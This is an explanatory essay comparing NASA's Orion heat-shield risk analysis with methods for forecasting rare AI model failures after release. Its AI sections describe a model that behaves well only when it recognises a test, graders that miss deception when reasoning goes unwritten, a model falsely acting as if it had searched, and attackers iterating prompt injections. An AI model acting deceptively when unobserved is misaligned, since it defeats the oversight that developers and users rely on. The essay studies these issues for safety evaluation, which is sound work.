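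In March 2023, before NASA knew why the char had come off, Hu told reporters that the shield had "a significant amount of margin leftover". Camarda replies in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that nobody can claim a margin without understanding how the shield fails, because a breach depends on the size of the lost pieces and on where and when they come off. Dan Rasky, a heat-shield specialist who spent more than 30 years at NASA, told Wattles that a shield losing big chunks is already on the point of failing, like somebody "at the edge of the cliff on a foggy day". Hu was probably right about Artemis I, given the Avcoat left intact, but that Avcoat is a poor guide to the next flight if the damage could easily have been deeper or in a worse place.

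Debris is a separate problem, because extra Avcoat under a hole keeps the structure cool but does not protect a parachute from the piece that broke off. To calculate that risk, engineers need to know how many pieces will come off, how large they will be and where the airflow will carry them. NASA's account of the investigation does not discuss debris, even though NASA OIG had warned seven months earlier that it could make a parachute fail. Fewer and smaller pieces would reduce the risk, so this part of the argument depended heavily on predicting the char loss.

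### From the path to the temperature at the glue

*Orion Aerosciences and Thermal Protection System Overview* (Vander Kam and Amar, 2021) explains how NASA chose the thickness of the Avcoat before the block design had flown. The capsule's speed, mass, lift and angle of descent determine the highest rate of heating, and engineers choose a material that can withstand it. The distance the capsule flies and the time it spends under parachutes determine how much heat the material absorbs in total, and therefore how thick it must be. The time under parachutes matters because the hot char keeps warming the layers beneath it after the capsule has slowed down.

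During reentry, heat carried to the surface by the flowing gas grows with the cube of the speed, and heat radiated by the glowing gas grows with at least the eighth power. Orion returns from the Moon about 40% faster than a SpaceX capsule returns from the space station, according to NASA OIG. All else being equal, Orion gets about 2.7 times as much heating from the flowing gas (1.4³) and about 15 times as much from radiation (1.4⁸). A test flight in low Earth orbit would therefore have been a poor substitute for a return from the Moon.

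Another model calculates how far heat gets into the Avcoat. Engineers adjusted it until it matched the material loss and internal temperatures measured in arc-jet tests. When they used it to set the Avcoat's thickness, they assumed that heat travels only straight inwards. They also accounted for the seams between blocks, where the filler wears away at a different rate from the Avcoat. Mild heating leaves the filler sticking out above the blocks, while strong heating leaves a gap. Each disturbs the gas flow and overheats a different part of the next block, so the engineers calculated the thickness needed at both places and used the larger value.

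A hole where char has broken off also disturbs the gas flowing over the shield. NASA tested damaged shapes in wind tunnels, but those tests could help only with holes similar to the ones engineers had thought to test.

Finally, the designers add thickness for uncertainty. McGuire and Vander Kam describe a method that treats errors in the path, the heating and the material separately and combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the three errors called for 2, 3 and 6 extra millimetres of Avcoat (invented numbers), the designers would add

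√(2² + 3² + 6²) = 7 millimetres,

and not the full 11. The saving is reasonable if the errors are independent, since all three are then unlikely to be at their worst on the same flight. On Artemis I, however, the path and the material were not independent sources of trouble. By NASA's explanation, the path made the material behave in a way that nobody had allowed for.

The 60 degrees subtracted at the glue has a similar weakness. The figure was set in the early years of the Orion programme, based on studies for earlier planetary missions that used several other materials. McGuire and Vander Kam checked it for Orion by running their model with randomly varied material properties. That is a sensible way to account for uncertainty in properties such as how well Avcoat conducts heat, but it doesn't account for a missing piece of Avcoat.

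This part of the calculation nevertheless gave NASA one of its best arguments. In 2021 Vander Kam and Amar put normal returns at 2,190 to 4,800 nautical miles, and NASA planned only about 1,700 for Artemis II. A shield thick enough for the longer flights should have Avcoat to spare on a shorter one, because less heat has time to soak in. NASA can make this argument without predicting cracks, but it holds only if any hole is shallow enough for the spare Avcoat to make up for it.

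### What the Crack Indicator Tool does

NASA's investigators predicted the cracking itself with a program called the Crack Indicator Tool. It used the heating expected on a reentry path to calculate how much gas the Avcoat would produce, how fast char would form and how the pressure inside would change over time. If the pressure got too high, the tool indicated that a crack might start. Engineers could then try a different path, such as one with a smaller skip, and see whether the warning went away.

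The weak point in this calculation is permeability. When gas flows steadily through a porous layer, the pressure needed to push it through is, roughly,

pressure = constant × (rate of gas flow) ÷ (permeability).

Suppose that Avcoat cracks at a pressure of 10 units, and that Avcoat of average permeability reaches 2 units on some path. These numbers are illustrative.

| Permeability compared with the average | Pressure | Margin before cracking |
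|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| average | 2 | 8 |
| one-fifth | 10 | 0 |
| one-tenth | 20 | −10 |
| one-thirtieth | 60 | −50 |

At the average permeability, the pressure is a fifth of what it takes to crack the material, but any spot with less than a fifth of that permeability would crack. An engineer who used only the average would report a comfortable margin even if the shield had such spots.

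Engineers deal with this kind of uncertainty through *Monte Carlo runs*. They run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and count how often the result is bad. Suppose they believe that permeability varies by a factor of 10, from about a third of the average to about three times the average, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. It then never falls below one-fifth of the average, the level below which cracks form, so none of 10,000 runs produces a crack. If they keep the same model and average but widen the assumed range to a factor of 1,000, about 27% of runs produce a crack. With a factor of 10,000, about 33% do.

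Camarda puts the variation in permeability within a single block at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Part of this variation is predictable, because Avcoat becomes much more permeable as it chars, and a model that tracks the charring can account for that part. An engineer would need to know how much permeability still varies between spots at the same stage of charring. The smaller this remaining variation is, the more the engineer can trust the tool to predict where the shield will crack.

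### Camarda's objections

Camarda says in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that the material's strength also varies, by more than a factor of ten, and its stiffness by a factor of 10 to 100. In the example above, a spot with a tenth of the normal strength would crack at 1 unit of pressure, so it would fail even with average permeability.

His main objection is that the tool predicts only whether a crack will start. If 27% of the runs produce a crack, the share that lose a piece could be anything from zero to 27%. The tool also doesn't predict the depth of the hole, which affects how hot the glue gets. Suppose the glue would reach 120°C under undamaged Avcoat, 170°C under a shallow hole and 280°C under a deep one. A shallow hole would use up less than half of the margin below 260°C and a deep hole would push the glue past 260°C, but the tool would give the same warning for both.

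Camarda also objects that the tool, which engineers calibrated on small flat samples, models only heating. He says it leaves out vibration, noise, the drag of the gas across the surface and any cracks that moisture caused before launch. A model can't predict cracks from a cause it omits, however many times engineers run it.

This is why Camarda thinks NASA misused Monte Carlo runs. Cracking, permeability and pressure affect one another, and if a model leaves out this feedback, varying its inputs won't correct the omission. More runs only reduce the sampling error. For the 27% in the example, that error is typically about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 runs and about 0.04 with a million, but the true figure could still be 5% or 60%. Camarda says that Apollo's engineers relied on worst cases and on testing things until they broke, and that during the shuttle years NASA came to treat probabilities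 as grounds for flying.

Few dispute the tool's limits. Olivas, who supported the flight, acknowledged to Wattles that the tool cannot predict how cracks grow. He told The New York Times that "Charlie is 100 per cent correct" and that NASA has no physics-based model of the cracking. Zimmerman's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* reproduces a reply to Isaacman in which Camarda says NASA's own Engineering and Safety Center found that analysis could not accurately predict even the start of cracks in flight.

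Camarda and Olivas disagreed about what to do next. Camarda wanted NASA to stop and assemble a team to build a model that included all the physics. Olivas thought such a model impractical and almost impossible because of the way Avcoat behaves. NASA had made some effort toward one, since it lists "multi-physics analysis" among the Engineering and Safety Center's contributions to the investigation. Olivas may well be right that waiting would not have produced the model Camarda wanted. But if nobody can build a good model, that doesn't make the simpler model more accurate, and it is also a reason to test the shield in flight without a crew or to use a better shield.

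### The evidence for the tool

Olivas trusted the tool because the investigators had compared its predictions with laboratory tests on Avcoat, and because it reproduced the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield. The laboratory comparison is good evidence, particularly if the engineers made their predictions before running the tests. The match with Artemis I is weaker evidence because it was not an independent prediction. According to TechSpot, the team had tuned the model using data from that flight as well as laboratory tests. The match is still some evidence for the model, since a model of something this complicated might have failed to fit the flight even after tuning.

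NASA also had its arc-jet results for both paths, which did not depend on the tool. After Artemis II landed, NASA said that the shield's performance was consistent with arc-jet tests done since Artemis I, as reported in FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?*

The tool was probably better at comparing two paths than at judging whether either was safe. Suppose it calculates a pressure of 12 units for the skip entry and 4 for the lofted entry, and the shield cracks at 10. If the tool underestimates every pressure by a factor of three, the true pressures are 36 and 12. The lofted entry is still much better, but the shield cracks on both paths. NASA therefore had good reason to say that the new path would reduce the char loss, but the comparison alone could not show that the remaining loss would be harmless.

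Engineers can work around an uncertain model by assuming the worst. NASA could have assumed, for example, that every crack would release a piece of char, and then calculated whether the structure would still stay cool. This doesn't require knowing how cracks grow, but engineers still have to decide how deep the holes could plausibly be. Camarda says the programme's engineers told Isaacman their answers were "conservative", meaning that any errors were on the safe side. Camarda objected that nobody can know this about a model that leaves out the way the shield fails.

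The timing of damage to the heat shield matters as much as its depth. Olivas told Wattles that the key was when the shield would crack and how far into the atmosphere the capsule would be by then. A hole exposes what is beneath it for minutes if it opens near the start of the heating, but for only a few seconds if it opens near the end. Olivas said the investigators' analysis of this had ended his doubts. Steve Scotti, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center who volunteered on an advisory team for the investigation, was also confident that the crew would be safe, but he called the risk moderate, not low. He said there was very little data to put into an analysis because the material changes every 20 seconds or so during reentry.

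### Heating the structure without the Avcoat

NASA had one argument that did not depend on predicting cracks. At the end of the January 2026 meeting at its headquarters, the leader of the investigating team presented a "torch test" of the composite structure beneath the shield. Scotti told Wattles that the structure had briefly survived reentry temperatures in testing. It could therefore serve as a final backup if the Avcoat failed badly enough to expose the underside of the capsule.

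The test matters because it starts with the Avcoat already gone. Its result doesn't depend on whether trapped gas, moisture or vibration removed the Avcoat, so it would hold even if the Crack Indicator Tool were useless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Avcoat has a 1 in 100 chance of failing somewhere, and that the structure would survive nine out of ten such failures. The risk to the capsule is then 1 in 1,000. If the cracking model is badly wrong and the chance of Avcoat failure is really 1 in 10, the risk to the capsule rises to 1 in 100, which is still a tenth of the risk if the structure could not survive any such failure.

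Camarda called the presentation a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate last throw in American football. He thought NASA was offering the structure as a backup because its main argument was weak. Even if that was NASA's motive, it does not affect the result. Scotti said nobody had put the structure there as a backup and NASA was lucky to have it, and Olivas stressed that NASA did not expect to rely on it.

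The key word in Scotti's description is "briefly," but neither Camarda nor Wattles gives the temperature of the torch used in the test or how long the sample lasted. A structure that could withstand, say, 30 seconds of direct heating would probably save the crew if a hole opened late in reentry, but not if one opened early. So the argument still needs an estimate of when the Avcoat might fail, which is one of the things the models predict badly.

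A torch also heats only a small area, without the pressure and drag of the gas around a capsule in flight. A hot spot on the real structure would sit under glue designed for no more than 260°C. If the glue around a hole gave way, the neighbouring blocks could come off too and make the hole larger. The structure would have to carry the forces of the descent while part of it was overheating. Even if the structure held, the lost Avcoat would still be trailing behind the capsule as debris.

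### The separation bolts

Before Artemis I, an error in NASA's thermal model of the separation bolts led NASA to calculate a positive margin when it should have been negative. Inspectors found the error only after the flight. NASA OIG explains that NASA requires the ends of the bolts to stay level with the material around them, because a gap lets in extra heat. On Artemis I, gaps opened at three of the four bolts.

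A metal bolt is much easier to model than cracking Avcoat. Monte Carlo runs might not have caught the error either, because they vary the inputs engineers know to be uncertain, and nobody suspected this one. The capsule survived, so it evidently had some margin that the corrected model did not include.

NASA OIG recommended that NASA repeat the bolt analysis before Artemis II flew, using updated models that accounted for the char loss, the modified bolts and any change in how Orion would fly. NASA agreed. If it had calculated the bolts' margin with old assumptions about the Avcoat, the result could have been wrong again. NASA also planned to redesign the bolt for later missions.

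Artemis I also damaged the launch tower, and as with the heat shield, the damage came from conditions that NASA's tests had left out. NASA had tested the effects of rocket noise on the tower mainly at frequencies above 150 hertz and had made no measurements below 20. For low frequencies, it relied mostly on data from the space shuttle. During the launch, vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz shook open the doors of the tower's electrical cabinets, and corrosive exhaust got in.

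### Putting a number on the risk

NASA had once calculated the probability that Avcoat cracking would destroy an Orion capsule. Before the uncrewed flight of 2014, the honeycomb shield cracked in several places while workers were making it. *Estimating Orion Heat Shield Failure due to Ablator Cracking* describes how engineers combined the chance of a crack during the flight with the chance that the structure would then overheat. The programme accepted a combined risk of 1 in 160,000. Two chances of 1 in 400 would give that figure, though the actual chances need not have been equal.

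NASA's published account of the Artemis I investigation gives no such figure for Artemis II. Pope told Scientific American that he put the risk of a heat-shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, but the article includes no calculation behind his range. Camarda called flying the modified path "playing Russian roulette" (Fortune, 2026), but he also told Wattles that the mission would probably return safely.

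A very small calculated risk is believable only if the chance of a serious mistake in the model is also very small. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in 160,000, but there is a 1% chance that it has missed something important and the real risk is 1 in 100. That possibility adds 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which is 16 times the calculated risk. Halving the calculated figure would then barely change the total. Engineers would do better to look for what the model has missed, or to add protection that doesn't depend on the model being right, as the structure under the Avcoat might have provided for a short time.

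## Estimating how often a known AI failure will happen after release

Orion had to survive one reentry, but people use a popular AI model hundreds of millions of times, so its developer needs to know how often a failure will happen. The simplest way to find out is to run the model many times before release and count the failures.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a developer has trained a model to stop making a known mistake, then runs 10,000 tests and never sees it. The mistake may be gone, or the developer may have been lucky. If the model still makes the mistake with probability *p* on each use, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* tests is

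(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By the usual convention, the developer rules out any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures a day.

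| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | about 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But a developer that wants to promise no more than one failure a day on this evidence alone needs 300 million clean tests, which is equivalent to three days of real use. Whether it needs to promise that depends on how serious the failure is. Miscounting the letters in a word is only a nuisance, even 30,000 times, but it would be a scandal if the system sent that many resignations without users' consent.

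The formula works only if the tests are independent, and they often aren't. If a developer writes 100 questions and has a program reword each one 100 times, it has 10,000 tests, but all the versions of a question may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 10,000 tests provide no more information than 100 would, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. How informative a result is, such as the 0% that Google reported for hidden attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, therefore depends on how many of the attacks were really different.

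The tests also have to resemble real use. Waymo's mileage record meets this requirement for city streets because it counts miles driven in real use. An unreleased model has no such record, so its developer must choose or invent the tests.

### Right once and right every time

A good average can hide how a model fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged about 86%, and the best got 92%.

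A model that scores 97% might always fail the same three questions in 100, or it might fail every question 3% of the time. In the first case, a developer can find the three questions and keep the model away from them, but this doesn't work if the model can fail on any question. Given several attempts, the leading models succeeded in every group, so they seem closer to the second case, with the ability to succeed but not reliably.

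Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. So a developer could reasonably tell users to check anything a model reads from a picture.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected weak spots for the exam, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. But inconsistency at this level matters when a job has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake only 74% of the time.

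### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

A model may fail on a question that it answered correctly a minute earlier, so one correct answer doesn't show how likely the question is to produce a failure. The developer could estimate that probability instead. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such estimates in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to show up in a test.

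Researchers begin by estimating the probability of failure for each question. They can ask the same question hundreds of times and count the bad answers. If the failure is one particular sentence, they can instead calculate its chance from the probabilities the language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. This is faster because they don't have to wait for the model to write the sentence, and it lets them measure chances as small as one in a billion.

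Next they look only at the riskiest questions. The riskiest of 1,000 questions is usually worse than the riskiest of 100, simply because a larger collection is more likely to include a bad one. Jones and colleagues found that this worsening follows a fairly regular curve. If *Q*(*n*) is the failure probability that only one question in *n* reaches, then for large *n*, roughly,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*).

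They choose the constants *C* and *k* to fit the ten riskiest questions in the test, then extend the curve to the number of questions expected after release. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

In the following example, with invented numbers, each tenfold increase in questions halves the logarithm.

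| Number of questions | Failure probability of the riskiest one | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

A developer that asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no failures. According to the forecast, though, 100,000 questions will probably include one that produces a failure a tenth of the time.

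The developer can also work out the chance of at least one failure anywhere, which is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the failure probability of one question. A million questions with a one-in-a-million chance each give a 63% chance of at least one failure, even though no single question looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts for the single riskiest request were within a factor of ten. The average error in those settings was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. Many of these errors hardly matter, because the probabilities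 were tiny. It matters more that the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real misuse. It counted an answer as a failure if the answer contained a keyword that suggested useful instructions, whatever the rest of the wording. The estimates in this experiment were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

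NASA could check the Crack Indicator Tool against only one cracked full-size shield, whereas Jones and colleagues could check their curve against many batches of requests they had not used to fit it. But all the batches came from the same source, and the imaginary attackers did not learn from their failures. The largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of requests, while a popular model may receive billions. To use the method for such a model, a developer has to assume that the curve keeps its shape well beyond the range anyone has checked.

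### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can test a new one on real conversations instead of invented questions. OpenAI removes identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model grades these replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. The same grader then checks real replies after release, so OpenAI can see how accurate the forecast was.

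Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on four OpenAI models, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The fairest test was on GPT-5.4. They published forecasts before its release, then improved their method and published new forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. They made the forecasts for the three earlier models in hindsight.

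The results for GPT-5.4 below compare the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

| Type of forbidden content | Failures on hard test prompts | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Real use per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
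| Extremism | 0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Scores on hard prompts do not show how often users will see a failure. The model produced hateful content about 150 times as often on those prompts as in real use, which makes sense because OpenAI chose them for being hard. The two categories in which the model passed every hard prompt are more worrying. One was non-violent wrongdoing, yet in real use the model still gave forbidden help of this kind about once in 9,000 replies.

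Hard prompts could still be useful if they showed whether a new model would fail more or less often than the last. Williams and colleagues checked 13 cases in which the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, and the replayed conversations did so in 12. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored 0%, so the test could not predict a direction.

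Replaying conversations did less well against a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay exactly as common as it had been with the previous model. The researchers found no evidence that replaying was more accurate overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but in only 3 of the 9 where it did not. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so it can't pick the better method for each one. Replaying is still worth doing, because assuming no change gives a developer no warning that a new model will be worse.

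OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the typical error at a factor of 1.5, but the worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. That error was for a failure OpenAI had known about since GPT-5.1, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and then behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the system that replayed the conversations and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

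This suggests that the forecasts will improve as OpenAI makes the replay more realistic. It has already tried this for coding assistants, which are much harder to replay because they read files, run programs and change things. An untested model acting on live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict, so OpenAI had another model imitate those systems' responses, with access to a copy of the code as it was at the time. When given a real session and an imitation, a third model could hardly tell which was which. In these tests, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

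Even a perfectly realistic test will likely miss failures that are too rare for its sample size. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones, but it would happen about ten times a day in a product that handles 100 million conversations daily.

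New kinds of failure are harder still to rule out, because the developer doesn't know what to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in their audit, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 real replies, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The simple 3/*n* limit would have given 1 in 230,000, but it applies to a single failure that the developer recognises every time.

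Another weakness is that the same grader produces both the forecast and the later count. Any misbehaviour it can't recognise is missing from both, so the forecast still looks accurate. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so it will miss more deception if future models write down less of their reasoning.

### Why real use departs from the forecast

The replayed conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on the model, so a failure that mostly affects long legal documents, for example, would hardly show up. Use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than it changed on average from that model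 to the next, partly because OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks.

When a new model is better than the last one, it is harder to estimate from old conversations how often a failure will happen. People give the new model work they would not have trusted the old one with, and the old conversations contain few examples of that work.

People who want the model to fail change their behaviour fastest. Suppose that an attack on a browsing assistant works once in 10,000 tries. One attacker can make 10,000 different attempts overnight, with a 63% chance that at least one works, and can then reuse or sell the successful version. After that, nearly all the attacks will be ones that work, so the original rate, which described attacks that nobody had selected, no longer applies. A forecast that is quite good for accidental failures can therefore be almost worthless for deliberate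 ones.

Copies of a model also share its faults. If 1,000 clinics use the same model and it has learned a wrong dose, they can all give that dose in the same week, whereas 1,000 doctors who each have a small chance of misremembering a dose will mostly get different drugs wrong on different days. The average number of errors over a year might be the same, but the model's errors are clustered, so a safe average can hide days with many errors. GPT-4o users experienced a mild version of this in April 2025, when an update made the model start flattering all of them at once.

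The figure of 30,000 failures a day in the earlier example is an average. If the failure depends on a topic that suddenly appears in the news, the model could fail only rarely for months and then a million times in an afternoon.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a heat-shield sample in an arc jet, a language model can often tell a test from real use, and if it behaves better in tests, its measured failure rate will be too low.

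Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 by giving a separate copy of the model complete records of tests and real conversations and asking it which were which. It classified at least 98.9% of the records in each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. The ordinary tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

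A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning while it worked. Explicit reasoning about whether somebody was testing its alignment appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the test, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Broader reasoning about how somebody might be checking or grading it appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment samples and 0.12% of real conversations. The researchers judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

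In a bad case, a model's ability to recognise tests could make its measured failure rate far too low. Suppose a model always behaves well when it believes somebody is testing it, and otherwise misbehaves once in 100 uses. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real uses for tests. It then misbehaves once in 10,000 uses in testing, but 95 times in 10,000 in real use. Testing therefore underestimates the real rate by a factor of 95, and even a million test runs would not correct the error, because they would only measure the rate in testing more precisely.

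No evidence shows that GPT-5.2 behaves like this. But the possibility undermines the alignment tests in particular, since they are meant to show what a model does when it thinks nobody is watching. Realistic replays are the best answer so far, but OpenAI points out that real conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally can't get them. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, their typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Based on their forecasts, they could still identify the better of two models more often than chance, but only 64% of the time.

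### What developers measure and what they argue

A system card usually mixes failure rates that the developer has measured with conclusions that it has reached by argument.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and hallucinations in conversations that users had flagged. These tests measure failure rates, but only on selected cases. The card also forecasts misbehaviour by replaying the coding work of OpenAI's own staff. That comes closer to a rate for ordinary use, although OpenAI's engineers may not use the model as its customers do.

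In November, OpenAI followed it with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which rates two newer models, Astra and Sol, by how dangerous their abilities could be. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Such a rating is a judgement about what a model can do. To justify the release, OpenAI also has to argue that its safeguards will hold, but its tests can give a failure rate only for the attacks that somebody tried.

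In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied more openly on argument. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose a very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The capability comparison rests on measurements. The absence of new concerns is a clean test result, so its strength depends on how many tests were run and how realistic they were. Anthropic carried over the "very low" judgement from Fable 5, and did not tie it to a stated number of failures.

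This kind of argument has some support. Williams and colleagues' simple forecast also assumed that a new model would behave like the last one, and it was hard to beat. But the argument works only while little changes, and any mistake in judging the original model carries over to every later model compared with it. On 1 September, less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's reason was greater uncertainty after several incidents, not a higher failure rate found in testing. Becoming less sure of an argument is a sensible response to surprises, but hard for an outsider to check.

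| Safety claim | What kind of claim it is | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's results against jailbreaks and prompt injection | Measured rate on chosen attacks | An attack nobody tried |
| GPT-6 Astra's expected misbehaviour in coding work | Forecast from replayed sessions | New uses, or failures too rare for the sample |
| GPT-6.2's ratings for dangerous abilities | Judgement based on tests | Abilities the tests failed to bring out |
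| Claude Opus 5's lack of new concerning properties | Absence of failures in tests | Too few tests, or a model that recognises them |
| Claude Fable 5's "very low" alignment risk | Argument | A mistaken assumption, or an incident nobody expected |

Developers should still include arguments as well as test counts, because a catastrophe that happens once in a billion uses is too rare to show up in a test of practical size. They have to argue against it in other ways, such as by giving evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause it. NASA's torch test supported a similar argument for Orion, because it addressed what would happen if the cracking model was wrong. But readers should not treat a phrase such as "very low" as a measured rate.

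### The safety margin in the EU's code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers to allow for errors like these. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

Before putting such a model on the market, a developer that has signed up to the chapter must compare each serious risk with levels it set in advance. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the developer must also work out a safety margin to allow for gaps and limitations in its earlier evaluations and the risk that its safeguards will fall short. A developer should therefore not release a model whose estimated risk is just inside the acceptable level if the estimate could easily be wrong. Orion's designers left a similar margin when they aimed to keep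 the glue 60 degrees below its limit.

The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, who could base it on how wrong past forecasts were. Suppose a developer decides it can accept 20 cases of some failure per 100,000 replies, and its replayed conversations predict five, so it appears to have a fourfold margin. If the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5, as OpenAI's typically were, the real rate could be 7.5, which is still acceptable. If it is as wrong as OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4, the real rate will be about 105. To cover that case, the developer would have to hold back any model with a forecast above about one case per 100,000, or have a reliable way to notice the failure soon after release and withdraw the model.

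## Reviewing the decision and accepting the risk

The engineers who calculated the heat shield's margin worked for the programme that had an interest in flying. NASA asked others to check their work, and four astronauts had to accept the result. AI companies have also begun to let outsiders examine their models. But no outsider has to agree before a release, and many of the people a failure could harm never learn about the decision.

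### Paul Hill's review team

The Moon to Mars programme, the part of NASA that runs Artemis, appointed an independent review team in April 2024. According to the NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the team was to review the data and the investigation, assess NASA's conclusions, and make recommendations to the Orion programme and the agency's leaders. The team's chair, Paul Hill, had been the lead flight director when the space shuttle returned to service after the 2003 Columbia accident. SpacePolicyOnline's *Paul Hill Leading IRB on Orion’s Heat Shield* quotes a NASA statement that the team included experts from outside the agency.

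Hill told Stahl that he went to meet the engineers on 24 April expecting to "wire-brush" them and tell them their plan would never work, but was happily surprised. A week later, the inspector general reported that NASA still had not determined the cause, so Hill had presumably heard only a provisional explanation. Because the investigation was still open, his team had a chance to influence it.

NASA's top officials had told the investigators to make sure they understood the physics before worrying about a flight rationale. This was sensible, but it meant the reviewers began by asking whether NASA had found the cause of the char loss, rather than whether a crew should fly. They agreed with NASA on the cause. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Identifies Root Cause of Orion Heat Shield Char Loss* reports that the review ended in late summer, while tests to help NASA choose a remedy were due to run until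 the end of November. Spaceflight Now adds that the team also endorsed the new reentry path, so it evidently considered the remedy at some point. NASA's own account mentions only the agreement on the cause.

Wattles reports that Danny Olivas, the former astronaut on the team, had serious doubts about flying a crew until January 2026, more than a year after the team had agreed on the cause. Somebody can know exactly why a shield cracked and still not want to put people behind it. But anyone who heard in December 2024 that independent experts agreed with NASA could easily have assumed that they all thought the flight was safe.

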